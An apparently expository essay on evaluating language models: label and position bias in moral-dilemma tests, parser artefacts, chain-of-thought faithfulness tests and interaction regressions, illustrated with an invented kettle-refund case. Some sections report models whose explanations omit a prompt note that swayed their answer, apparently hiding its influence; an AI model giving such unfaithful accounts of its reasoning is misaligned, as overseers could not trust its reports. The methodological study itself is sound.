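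Consistent answers do not rule out this problem. Meyer and colleagues found that across 29 scales and tasks, models' answers agreed with one another less as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose (a correlation of −0.95). Reversing the response scale for every item did not remove the pattern. On average, the commercial models had about half as much bias as the open-weight models, but still more than the average person.

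The same check would help with the confidence scores near 100 that Mao and Cacioli collected. The evaluator could ask "How likely is it that your answer is correct?" in half the trials and "How likely is it that your answer is wrong?" in the other half, with each trial in a fresh conversation. A model that replied 95 to both questions would have a bias of 45, the distance from the scale's midpoint of 50, and its replies would contain no information about its confidence.

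### When the test materials are unbalanced

A model's preference for a label distorts results even more if the materials are unbalanced. Oh and Demberg (2025) found this in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, when they re-examined a study by Takemoto. Takemoto had asked several models to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2" in dilemmas about self-driving cars, and reported that they mostly shared human preferences, such as sparing people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

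Oh and Demberg first reproduced the published result for Llama 2 7B with 50,000 scenarios. They then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" and kept the scenarios the same. The model chose (B) almost every time it gave a valid answer, and nearly all its apparent moral preferences reversed.

Always choosing (B) produced apparent preferences, when it should have produced none, because Takemoto's program had distributed the outcomes unevenly between the labels. In 6,256 of the 8,342 scenarios that differed in group size, the first case spared the larger group. A model that always picked the first case would therefore be counted as sparing the larger group 75% of the time, and one that always picked the second, 25% of the time. The imbalance matters less for the original labels, because Llama 2 chose Case 1 in 53% of its valid replies, and a lean of that size would by itself create a difference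 of only about three percentage points.

Oh and Demberg generated balanced scenarios and tested eight models. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, chose Case 2 in 99% and 96% of scenarios and showed almost no preference on many of the moral dimensions. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had clearer preferences, but these often differed from the ones Takemoto had reported.

They then tested four open-weight models on 16 versions of the prompt, which varied the labels, order, punctuation and minor wording. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.6% of scenarios, and the three smaller models did so in 1.3% or fewer. The models sampled their answers with some randomness, so some answers would have changed even with an identical prompt. Complete agreement is also a strict standard, which a model choosing at random between two answers would meet only 0.003% of the time.

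As a control, Oh and Demberg asked the models to choose between killing a group and sparing it, which has an obvious answer. Llama 3.1 70B was right 99% of the time with the case labels and 94% with the letters, so difficulty following the format doesn't explain why its choices on the dilemmas changed. Llama 2 was right 90% of the time with the case labels but only 51% with the letters, which is about chance, so its moral choices under the letter format can't be interpreted.

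Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier claims about models' moral judgments cannot be upheld. Their conclusion is convincing for the small models and for any result that depends on the unbalanced scenarios. It is less convincing for Llama 3.1 70B, which was most consistent in sparing more lives and in sparing people over pets, preferences Takemoto had reported. Their further claim that the models can't reason about moral dilemmas is harder to establish by changing the wording, because a small change could also tip a close decision in a model that does weigh the values.

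### Separating the label from the order

When an evaluator swaps two options in the usual way, each option changes both its label and its position in the list. Oh and Demberg also swapped the labels alone, so that the prompt listed Case 2 before Case 1. Comparing the two tests shows whether the label or the position affects the model's answer.

| What determines the choice | Labels swapped, order kept | Options swapped under fixed labels |
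|---|---|---|
| Content | Same scenario | Same scenario |
| Label | Other scenario | Other scenario |
| Order | Same scenario | Other scenario |

With the case labels, Mistral 7B changed its answer in 10% of scenarios when only the labels moved and in 78% when the options moved. Oh and Demberg interpret this as a preference for a label. Their standard of 0% requires counting a change whenever the model chose a different scenario. If they counted this way, the pattern fits a preference for the option listed first or last much better than a preference for a label.

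Listing Case 2 or (B) first is unusual and can itself cause errors. In the control experiment, it lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy with letters from 98% to 79%. An evaluator should therefore use this layout to diagnose a problem, not as one of the main formats.

The choice of remedy depends on whether models are responding to an option's letter or its position. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that the letter matters more, and reports a preference for A across 43 models that persisted when the order was random. Removing the letters is one remedy, but it lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on one standard test and 7.0 on another. Statistical corrections need the probability of each answer, which commercial services rarely provide.

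With more than two options, a single swap is not enough. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) arranges the options so that each appears in each position equally often. For three options, the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 are sufficient. If there is a correct answer, the evaluator can also move it through every position and plot accuracy against position, as in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026). Averaging over the positions still hides a lock on one position, so the evaluator has to report the separate results here too.

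### Replies that never reach an answer

All of these checks assume that the parser, the program that extracts the answer from each reply, works correctly. Won and colleagues found that their first parser had created a position lock in their data because it accepted any A or B in the reply. On one dilemma, 26 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 40 replies were refusals or hedges, such as saying it could not reduce the choice to A or B, and the parser took a letter from each. When they required the reply to begin with A or B, the lock on that dilemma disappeared.

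The stricter rule suits a format that asks for one letter, but it would misclassify a reply that gives its reason first and begins with the word "A". Each format needs its own rule, tested against replies that a person has read.

Refusals can also depend on the condition. Opus declined to choose in 74 of 720 draws through the direct API and in none through the subscribers' program. In a separate run, adding the agent-style system prompt reduced its refusals from 85 to zero. If the evaluator drops refusals, the two conditions no longer contain the same mix of dilemmas, and those hardest for the model to answer may be missing from only one condition.

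For a yes-or-no outcome, it is easy to calculate how much missing replies could change the result. If $k$ of $n$ replies are refunds and $m$ are missing or unreadable, the refund rate lies between $k/n$ and $(k+m)/n$. Suppose the model refunds in 100 of 200 answer-first replies (50%), with none missing. Under reason-first, there are 80 refunds, 100 replacements and 20 missing replies. The refund rate among readable reason-first replies is 44%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 50%, so the formats might not differ.

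Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, checked whether unfinished replies explained why a model made more errors when it gave its reasoning before its answer. In their task, the model sees a picture and three statements and has to pick the statement that the picture supports. InternVL2-8B had an error rate of 9.8% when it reasoned first and 8.4% when it answered first. 16 of the 500 reason-first replies ended before they reached an answer, compared with none of the answer-first replies. Removing those 16 lowered the reason-first error rate only to 9.3%, and Hoque and Hossain concluded that missing answers did not explain the gap.

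That conclusion is right about the direction of the gap. The rates correspond to 49 errors in 500 replies and 45 in 484, so only four of the 16 unfinished replies had counted as errors. The scoring program must have marked the other 12 correct, presumably through a fallback rule. Counting all 16 as wrong would raise the reason-first error rate to 12.2%. A fair comparison should also remove the same 16 items from the answer-first results. Answer-first made 42 errors in total, so its error rate on the remaining 484 items could be at most 8.7%, which is still below the reason-first rate of 9.3%.

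InternVL2's original gap was only seven items, however, and Hoque and Hossain report no significance test for it. Their main evidence comes from another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose error rate fell from 9.2% to 5.0% when it answered first. Answering first corrected 29 answers and made eight correct ones wrong (p = 0.00075). Hoque and Hossain didn't keep Qwen's full replies, so they couldn't count the unfinished ones. If Qwen also left 16 unfinished, and answering first corrected all of them, those replies would account for 16 of the net gain of 21. The check is reassuring about InternVL2, but missing answers could still explain much of Qwen's larger effect.

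### The order of the checks

The evaluator should run the checks in this order, because a failure in an early one can make the later ones meaningless.

1. Before collecting any replies, count how often each outcome appears under each label and in each position, and correct any imbalance.
2. Save the full text of every reply. Read a sample from every cell, including replies that the parser accepted, and compare the parser's answers with your own.
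3. Count refusals, unfinished replies and unreadable replies separately in each cell. If the counts differ between formats, calculate the range that the missing replies allow.
4. Give the model questions with obvious answers in every format. If it fails them in one format, don't interpret its other choices in that format.
5. Report the results for each labelling separately, and compare the number of locked items with the number expected by chance. Treat an average near 50% as uninterpretable until this is done.
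6. For ratings and yes-or-no questions, reverse the wording of half the items and estimate the response bias.
7. If a format fails, repair it and collect the replies again for every condition that used it. Record the client, the system prompt and the thinking setting, since a change in any of them may bring the problem back.

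## Checking whether a finding about faithfulness belongs to the test

Suppose the model refunds the kettle and explains that the customer had already waited two weeks. To judge whether that explanation is faithful, the evaluator has to find out whether the wait influenced the refund. Evaluators usually do this by changing something and running the model again. They corrupt a step of the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes, alter a factor that the explanation cites, or ask the model to predict its answer under a change and then make the change. The format can produce the result in all three tests.

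### Corrupting a step of the reasoning

In a corruption test, the evaluator gives the model a question and a finished chain of reasoning, asks for the answer and records the accuracy. The evaluator then replaces some of the steps with wrong ones and asks again. If $c$ is the intact chain and $c^P$ is the chain with the steps at positions $P$ corrupted, the result is

$$\Delta_P = \text{accuracy}(c^P) - \text{accuracy}(c).$$

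Researchers often take a large fall as a sign that the answer depends on those steps, and no fall as a sign that it doesn't.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found a flaw in this reading. In many benchmarks the chain ends with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the end of the chain corrupts that sentence too, so accuracy may fall because the model copies the wrong number.

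The study covers ten open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Garcia divided each chain into thirds and corrupted one third at a time by swapping arithmetic operators and adding one to numbers. He then repeated the test with only the final answer sentence removed. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B.

| Part corrupted | Answer sentence present | Answer sentence removed |
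|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97% | 89.7% |
| Last third | 21% | 92.0% |

With the answer sentence present, only the last third seems to matter. Without it, corrupting the last third lowers the score by 4 points instead of 76, and the middle third becomes the most important. The stripped test used 300 problems, but Garcia gives the size of the original test as 100 in some places and 300 in others. The reported p-value (0.022) is for whether the 4-point drop differs from zero, not whether the two formats differ. The difference between formats is clear enough without a test, since the 95% confidence intervals are 67 to 84 points for the drop with the answer sentence and about 1 to 7 points for the drop without it.

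Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer and counted how often they repeated the wrong answer. The last column below shows the results.

| Model | Corrupting the last third, sentence present | Corrupting the last third, sentence removed | Repeated a wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −76.0 points | −4.0 points | 63% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | −21.0 | +2.0 | 47% |
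| Qwen 2.5 7B | −59.5 | +11.7 | 59% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0 | −2.7 | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −17.0 | −2.0 | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | none given | 0.0 | 1% |

Most of these figures come from 100 to 300 problems, though the first figure for Qwen 2.5 7B comes from 1,000 and the last figure for Qwen 2.5 3B comes from 500. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern on 100 competition mathematics problems. Corrupting the last third lowered its score by 63 points when the answer was present and by 3 points when it was not.

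Larger Qwen 2.5 models copied the wrong answer less often, but size doesn't fully explain the decline. Two other models with about 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B, copied it 30% and 48% of the time. Garcia's summary makes the decline look steeper by starting from 100% for Qwen 2.5 7B. That figure comes from a version of the test with a stronger wrong ending, and it counts answers with the wrong sign as matches. Counting only exact matches gives 30%, although the model never gave the correct answer under either rule.

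Two rows fit Garcia's account less well than he suggests. Qwen3 8B lost nothing when the answer sentence was present and a little when it was absent, the opposite of the predicted pattern. For Qwen 2.5 32B, he concludes that the artefact has vanished, but his table of corruption results has no figure for this model with the sentence present. The near-zero drop after the sentence is removed can't establish that the artefact has vanished, because the smaller models show the same thing. The 1% in the last column is better evidence for his conclusion.

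Removing the sentence also caused problems. When Garcia replaced it with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen 2.5 7B reversed the sign of 94 answers out of 100. A more neutral sentence helped, but accuracy on intact chains was still only 27.3%, compared with 60.6% originally. Garcia therefore looked separately at the 76 problems that the model solved in both formats. Corrupting the last third of the chain made the model fail 74 of them with the answer sentence present and eight without it. That contrast is informative, but the p-value he gives for the eight failures is not, because he had selected problems with correct answers and corruption could only make them wrong. In the full sample of 300, corruption corrected 45 answers and spoiled 10.

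These results don't mean that the models ignored the reasoning. Given the reasoning without the answer sentence, Qwen 2.5 3B solved 96% of the problems, compared with 6% from the question alone, so it must have used the steps. When Garcia stopped the same model after the first step of its own reasoning and asked for an answer, the model was right 2% of the time, compared with 56% after the full reasoning. Another experiment tested each combination of correct or corrupted reasoning with a correct or wrong final answer, using 300 problems per combination.

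| Qwen 2.5 3B | Correct final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Correct reasoning adds 5 points to accuracy when the final answer is right and 38 points when it is wrong. For Qwen3 8B, it adds about 1 point and 31 points respectively. Garcia summarises the effect of reasoning in that model as about 1 point, but this counts only the cases where the final answer is right and accuracy has almost no room to rise.

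He proposes three controls for any corruption study:

1. Ask the question without the chain. If accuracy is about as high as with the chain, corrupting steps can't show whether they matter.
2. Record where the chain states its final answer.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

The original results for Qwen 2.5 3B would pass the first and third controls and still mislead. Repeating the whole test without the answer sentence exposes the problem, and Garcia recommends doing this whenever the final answer always appears in the same place. The position of the wrong answer also matters. When he moved it to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5 7B followed it in 2% of cases instead of 59%.

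Garcia modelled his procedure on a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, but used different models and data. His results show that this kind of test can be misleading, but they don't show that the earlier study's conclusions were wrong.

### Altering a factor that the explanation cites

If a model says it gave a refund because of the two-week wait, the evaluator can change the wait to one day and see whether the refund disappears. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) uses this test and a complementary one. A factor's necessity score is the share of trials in which changing it changes the output. Its sufficiency score is the share in which the output stays the same when the factor is kept and the other changeable information is removed.

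They applied both tests to two tasks with 100 invented cases each. In one, a model matched a client, described by 18 features, with one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt containing three or four risky passages, such as a jailbreak attempt or a request for illegal advice. The model also ranked the three factors that had most influenced its decision. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning, with three trials per altered input.

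A preliminary test compared two matched prompts for the ranking. One let the model name factors in its own words, and the other supplied a list of permitted names. When the same request was repeated with free wording, 92.9% of the ranking's three positions changed in the advisor task and 85.8% in the risk task, compared with 23.5% and 24.0% with fixed names.

When models word their reasons freely, a paraphrase can be counted as a change of reason. If a model first cites "price, damage, delay" and then "cost of the kettle, cracked lid, two-week wait", every position in its list has changed, though the reasons are the same. The free-wording result therefore doesn't establish that models have no stable view of their reasons. Pawar and colleagues recognise this, and they also warn that a stable list need not be faithful. They don't report how much of the instability came from paraphrase. An evaluator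 could find out by having a person match the free replies to the fixed names and then counting the changes again.

Fixed names solve one problem but may create others. A model can't cite a factor that isn't on the list, and if it has to name exactly three, it will name three even when only one mattered. The fixed-name prompt also told the model to consider whether changing a feature would change the outcome, and whether that feature alone would determine it. The test measures those same two properties, so the model might rank factors less accurately if it were only asked "Why?"

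The rankings agreed only partly with the measured scores. In the advisor task, their average correlation was 0.35 with both necessity and sufficiency. In the risk task, it was 0.43 with necessity and 0.58 with sufficiency. At least one uncited factor had a higher necessity score than the weakest cited one in 57.6% of advisor cases. The figure was 25.8% in the risk task, but there the format limits omissions, because citing three factors out of three or four leaves at most one uncited. The advisor figure may be too high, since it compares the best of 15 uncited scores with the worst of three cited ones. Each score comes from only three trials, so some uncited factors will score higher by chance.

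In the advisor task, the first reason a model cited tended to matter more than the third under both methods that Pawar and colleagues used to change factors. For two of the models, they replaced a factor's value with either a very different value or "[UNKNOWN]". Average necessity fell from 0.62 for the first cited factor to 0.32 for the third with the different value, and from 0.53 to 0.25 with "[UNKNOWN]".

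A third method shows how much of a necessity score may be unrelated to the cited factor. In the risk task, the researchers replaced a passage with another expressing the same kind of risk. The rating still changed about 31% of the time for the first cited factor, compared with 71% when the replacement expressed a different kind of risk. Eftekharizadeh recommends reading such a result as the excess over a control that disturbs the input in a similar way but leaves out the factor being tested. Here the excess is about 40 percentage points, so an evaluator who reported 71% would overstate the effect of the kind of risk by including changes caused by rewording alone.

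### Asking the model to predict its own answer

The evaluator can also ask the model what it would do if the kettle were expensive, then show it the expensive version and compare its prediction with what it does. Javadov and colleagues did this with missing pictures and text. Deleting one instruction from their prompt raised the median predicted change on the film-genre task from 10.3% to 32.0%.

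The main finding held under the new wording. When the researchers supplied the missing input, the median share of answers that changed on the same task was 68.8%, still more than twice the higher prediction. They tried four alternative wordings on two models and four tasks, starting from each of the two inputs, which gives 64 comparisons. Actual change exceeded predicted change in 52 of these, equalled it in eight and fell below it in four, by at most 6.9 points. The comparisons aren't independent, because the four wordings shared the same 16 measurements of actual change. Even so, the wording greatly affected the size of the error but rarely its direction.

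Javadov and colleagues checked another possible artefact. They had measured actual change by comparing an answer given alongside a self-report with one given on its own, which mixed the effect of the missing input with the effect of asking for a report. When they used the answer-only prompt for both answers, the median change on the film task for the eight open-weight models fell from 72.2% to 60.6%, still well above the predicted 8.8%. Actual change also still exceeded predicted change in all 16 comparisons when they switched on thinking for two small models.

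The researchers could not tell how much of the change came from the content of the missing input. Models might change their genre lists whenever the prompt changes, and merely asking for a report altered more than half of the lists. A control with an unrelated poster would help. If the lists changed just as often, the models would be failing to predict their own instability rather than failing to recognise the value of the evidence.

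The result also depends on the standard used to judge the explanation. Javadov and colleagues also used 55 driving questions for which annotators had marked the camera view that held the answer. When a model's explanation credited just one of two sets of views, that set contained the marked view 97.3% of the time. When the researchers instead inferred the decisive set from how the model answered with each set alone, that set contained the marked view 86.9% of the time. An explanation can therefore identify the right evidence and still score badly as a prediction of the model's behaviour.

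### Changing words that should not matter

Some tests instead change something that should not affect the self-report. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, four models tried to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, they had to rate their own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Half of the main runs included a tool that was described as resetting the model's internal state but had no effect on the task. The other half included a neutral status check. Each model had ten runs per condition.

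The table shows the average change in the rating between the tool call and the next action. For the last column, the researcher also told the model to treat the tool's language about strain as cosmetic and to report only on task progress.

| Model | Relief tool | Neutral tool | Relief tool with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.48 (16 uses) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | Never used |
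| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −2.41 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.12 |

Across the four models, the relief tool lowered ratings by 0.87 points more than the neutral one (p < 0.001), though the difference for GPT-5.1 alone could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Ratings still fell by a similar amount, 1.29 points, when the tool kept its relief description but gave a neutral reply. In Gemini and Grok, the effect also persisted after an instruction to ignore the framing.

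The test may still exaggerate the effect. The tool's description told models to use it when they noticed "elevated processing strain", so a model that called it while reporting no strain would contradict itself. Part of the fall could come from models raising their rating to match the call and then returning it to normal. Comparing the ratings just before and just after the call would separate this from any effect of using the tool.

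This objection doesn't explain the results from whole sessions as easily. In all four models, ratings rose less when the relief tool was available than when the neutral tool was. Grok's average, for example, rose by 1.26 points from early to late in the session with the relief tool, compared with 2.78 with the neutral tool. The models made no progress on the task, so the ratings are a poor guide to progress whether the wording altered an internal state or only the report of it.

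### Explaining a chosen answer and justifying an imposed one

Evaluators sometimes write the answer themselves and then ask the model to explain it. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, a note in the prompt claimed that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. For the tests on the model's internal activity, he wrote in that option as the answer and followed it with "Why did you choose (X)? Because".

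The advantage of fixing the answer is that the explanation can't change just because the answer did. If the evaluator raises the kettle's price and the model switches from a replacement to a refund, its explanation will change because it has to justify a different answer. With the answer fixed at "refund", any change in the explanation must come from the price.

The drawback is that the question may rest on a false premise. Suppose the model would almost always have sent a replacement, but the evaluator has written "refund" as the model's answer. The model didn't choose the refund, so its explanation can't be a faithful report of that choice. It can only show how the model justifies a refund.

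It may be impossible to tell from the text whether the model chose an answer or the evaluator imposed it. If the preceding text is identical, the probabilities for the explanation are the same whether the model or the evaluator wrote "refund". This doesn't hold when the model uses hidden reasoning before answering, because an imposed answer has no such reasoning behind it. The same sentence about the two-week wait could be accurate if the model chose the refund but false if the evaluator imposed it. Evaluators should therefore say which kind of answer they used, and check how often the model chooses the imposed answer on its own.

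Holding the answer fixed can also make two things change at once. When Eftekharizadeh changed the note to name a different option, the note also stopped agreeing with the answer under discussion. He points out that his design can't separate the effects of these two changes.

A similar worry arises when models are given reasoning they didn't write, but one such result held up. Garcia's reasoning chains came from the benchmark, so models might have copied the final answer only because the reasoning wasn't their own. To check, he had Qwen 2.5 3B write its own chains, then changed their final answers to wrong ones. The model followed the wrong answer 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the benchmark's chains, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.24).

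### Splitting replies by whether the model followed a cue

Notes like Eftekharizadeh's are common in faithfulness tests because the evaluator knows they influence the answer. Across 2,116 questions, his note made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose the wrong option it named. Few explanations mentioned the note: 1.75% for Qwen3 1.7B, 0.43% for Llama 3.2 3B and 6.43% for Qwen3 8B.

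An evaluator might then compare replies that followed the note with replies that resisted it.

| Model | Mentioned the note after following it | Mentioned the note after resisting it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.84% | 1.12% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.53% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.12% | 16.70% |

The last row suggests, but can't establish, that Qwen3 8B hides the note's influence when it gives in and mentions the note when it doesn't. The evaluator chose which questions carried a note but didn't control which replies fell into each group, because that depended on whether the model gave in. The model probably resisted on the questions it found easier, and easy questions may lead to different explanations for reasons unrelated to hiding the note's influence.

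Suppose a note in the shop's system recommends a replacement for each of 200 complaints. Suppose also that the model mentions the note in 30% of its explanations for easy complaints and 10% of those for hard ones, whether or not it followed the note.

| | Followed the note | Resisted the note |
|---|---|---|
| Easy complaints | 6 of 20 mention it (30%) | 24 of 80 mention it (30%) |
| Hard complaints | 8 of 80 mention it (10%) | 2 of 20 mention it (10%) |
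| All complaints | 14 of 100 (14%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

Following the note makes no difference to either kind of complaint, yet the bottom row shows a 12-point gap. Statisticians call this problem conditioning on a post-treatment variable. Splitting replies by whether the model volunteered a reason has the same problem.

Eftekharizadeh treats the split as exploratory and doesn't explain it. He also writes that his tests of internal activity don't condition on whether an explanation mentioned the note, which he calls a post-treatment variable. That seems to conflict with his description of the sample for those tests, which includes only questions where the note changed the answer and the explanation didn't mention it.

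The tool experiment has the same weakness, because it measures the immediate change in ratings only when a model calls the tool. Claude Opus 4.5 never called the relief tool when it was told to ignore the tool's framing, so we don't know whether the instruction would have removed the immediate effect. The model's average rating over whole sessions doesn't have this problem, because it includes every run. That average was 3.01 with the relief tool, 3.53 with the relief tool and the instruction, and 3.65 with the neutral tool.

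In the kettle example, the evaluator can compare all replies to complaints with a note against all replies to the same complaints without one. To find out whether the note has a different effect on hard cases, the evaluator should first run every complaint several times without the note and group the complaints by how consistently the model answers. Because this grouping doesn't depend on the note, comparisons within each group remain fair.

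## Testing whether the format changes the effect

Once the materials are balanced and the parser reads every format correctly, the evaluator can test whether the kettle's price affects refunds more under one format than another. The test uses one term in a regression, the interaction between price and format. Most mistakes come from reading a different coefficient or from having too few replies to estimate this one.

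### What each coefficient means

Let $y_i$ be 1 if reply $i$ gives a refund and 0 if it sends a replacement. Let $P_i$ be 1 for an expensive kettle and 0 for a cheap one, and let $F_i$ be 1 for reason-first and 0 for answer-first. The regression is

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 P_i + \beta_2 F_i + \beta_3 P_i F_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the difference between a single reply and the average for its cell. In the first invented example, the model refunded 30% of cheap kettles and 60% of expensive ones under reason-first, and 50% of both under answer-first. Those rates give the following coefficients.

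| Coefficient | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | Refund rate for cheap kettles under answer-first | 50% |
| $\beta_1$ | Effect of price under answer-first | 0 points |
| $\beta_2$ | Effect of switching to reason-first, for cheap kettles | −20 points |
| $\beta_3$ | Effect of price under reason-first minus its effect under answer-first | +30 points |

The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the effect of price in the format coded 0, though it is easily mistaken for the overall effect. If the evaluator codes reason-first as 0 instead, $\beta_1$ becomes 30 and $\beta_3$ becomes −30, although no reply has changed. Coding each factor as −½ and +½ avoids the confusion. Then $\beta_1$ is the main effect of price (15 points), $\beta_2$ is the main effect of format (−5 points), and $\beta_3$ is still 30.

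*Scaling In, Not Up?* (Simons, 2026) fitted a regression of this kind to 450 interpretations of one footnote from a 1975 paper on citation analysis. GPT-5 had to propose what the footnote's citations were doing beyond giving credit. One prompt asked for five hypotheses straight away, while the other took the model through three checking steps first. Simons combined each prompt with each of three "nudges": no examples, examples he thought fitted the footnote, and examples he thought fitted it badly. Each of the six combinations had 15 runs, which produced 75 hypotheses.

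Simons then marked which of 21 recurring ideas each hypothesis contained. One idea was that the footnote plays down a critical article by Gilbert and Woolgar. The counts below come from his results.

| | No examples | Fitting examples | Effect of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step prompt | 12 of 75 (16.0%) | 15 of 75 (20.0%) | +4.0 points |
| Four-step prompt | 8 of 75 (10.7%) | 18 of 75 (24.0%) | +13.3 points |

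With the one-step prompt and no examples as the baseline, the intercept is 16.0 and the coefficients are +4.0 for the examples, −5.3 for the four steps and +9.3 for the product of the two. Simons included the product terms in every regression but mainly reported each factor's effect averaged over the other factor, which for the examples is about 9 points. That average is suited to his question of how each part of the prompt shifts the interpretations. The coefficient of 9.3 measures how much the effect of the examples differs between the two structures.

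### Adding complaints and wordings to the model

The simple regression treats every reply as independent. In practice, the replies to one complaint resemble each other, and so do the replies to one wording of the request. A mixed model, which combines fixed coefficients with randomly varying ones, allows for both. For complaint $i$, wording $j$ and draw $r$, it can be written as

$$y_{ijr} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + (\beta_1 + a_i + d_j)P + (\beta_2 + b_i)F + (\beta_3 + c_i)PF + \varepsilon_{ijr}.$$

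The $\beta$ coefficients now describe the average complaint and the average wording. The term $u_i$ raises or lowers the refund rate for a particular complaint, perhaps because the customer is unusually sympathetic. The terms $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ let the effects of price, format and their combination differ between complaints. Each wording belongs to one format. The term $v_j$ raises or lowers the refund rate under a particular wording, and $d_j$ makes price matter more or less under it. In the model, each complaint and wording term varies around zero, with a spread estimated from the data.

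Evaluators are more likely to leave out $d_j$ than any other term. Suppose an evaluation has one wording per format, and price matters more under the reason-first wording, "Weigh the two options in a sentence or two", than under the answer-first wording. The cause might be the order of reason and answer or the word "weigh", and no statistical method can separate the two, however many replies the evaluator collects. With ten wordings per format, the evaluator can use the statistical model to compare the difference between formats with the differences among wordings of the same format.

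### Significant in one format but not in the other

Suppose an evaluator estimates a slope of 2.0 in one format and 0.8 in another, each with a standard error of 0.9. The first slope is 2.2 standard errors from zero, which is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the second is 0.9 standard errors from zero, which is not. The evaluator might then report that the effect exists in one format and not in the other.

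The slopes differ by 1.2. If the estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.9^2} = 1.27.$$

The difference is therefore less than one standard error from zero (p = 0.35), and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to 3.7. The data are compatible with identical slopes and also with a large difference in favour of the first format. Using the same complaints in both formats can make the estimated difference more precise, because the errors in the two estimates then tend to go in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5 between the estimates, the standard error falls to 0.9, but a difference of 1.2 still isn't significant.

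The same mistake can also hide a difference between formats. With the same standard errors, slopes of +1.5 and −1.5 would both miss the threshold, but the difference between them would pass it (3.0 divided by 1.27 is 2.4).

In Simons's counts, the fitting examples had an effect of 13.3 points under the four-step prompt and 4.0 points under the one-step prompt. If the hypotheses are treated as independent, the standard errors are 6.1 and 6.3, so only the first effect is significant. But the difference between the two effects, 9.3 points with a standard error of 8.7, is not significant. Simons grouped the hypotheses by run, which would change these standard errors somewhat, but there is little reason to claim from these counts that the four steps made the examples more effective.

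He does suggest that the examples and the prompt format have a joint effect on another idea, that the footnote aligns its authors with one of the scholars it cites. With the fitting examples, this idea appeared in eight hypotheses under the four-step prompt and three under the one-step prompt. Without examples, it appeared in five under each. The interaction is 6.7 points with a standard error of about 5.9, so this claim also needs more data.

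*PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) reports the interaction tests needed to support such claims. Its benchmark has 1,886 multiple-choice questions, in English and Chinese, about what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Eight models answered directly, after general step-by-step reasoning, or after reasoning about the speaker's mental state (Theory-of-Mind prompting). The questions came from purpose-written stories, brief dialogues or extended dialogues.

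Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on brief dialogues by 4.53 points, and reasoning about mental states raised it on extended dialogues by 4.58. Both gains were significant in each language. In the regression, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was larger on brief dialogues than elsewhere, with an interaction of 0.247 (standard error 0.065, p < 0.001) on the log-odds scale described below. The corresponding interaction for mental-state reasoning on extended dialogues was not significant (0.083, p = 0.24).

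Cao and colleagues state that the mental-state gain is "not reliably larger than in other settings". They still suggest why it might be larger in extended dialogue, where clues to a speaker's perspective are spread over several turns. That explanation may be right, but the test neither established the difference nor ruled it out. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.07, so the interaction could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.22, nearly as large as the one for step-by-step reasoning.

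### How many replies an interaction needs

An interaction is harder to estimate than a main effect because it compares two differences. Suppose $N$ independent replies are divided equally among the four combinations of price and format, and individual replies have standard deviation $\sigma$. The main effect of price compares two groups of $N/2$ replies, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

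The interaction adds and subtracts four averages, each based on $N/4$ replies. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}},$$

which is twice as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so halving one takes four times as many replies. An interaction as large as the main effect therefore needs about four times the sample for the same chance of detection. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, its standard error has to be halved again, and the total rises to about 16 times.

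The next table applies this to a main effect of 15 points. It assumes refund rates near 50%, where yes-or-no replies vary most, and an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance at the 5% level, which requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors.

| Price effects under the two formats | Interaction | Replies needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 0 points | 30 points | 350 |
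| 22.5 and 7.5 points | 15 points | 1,400 |
| 18.75 and 11.25 points | 7.5 points | 5,600 |

Detecting the main effect also takes about 350 replies. Detecting the interaction in the top row takes no more than that because an effect that disappears completely under one format produces an interaction twice as large as the average effect. The interaction is harder to detect when the effect appears under both formats and differs only in size, which is probably common.

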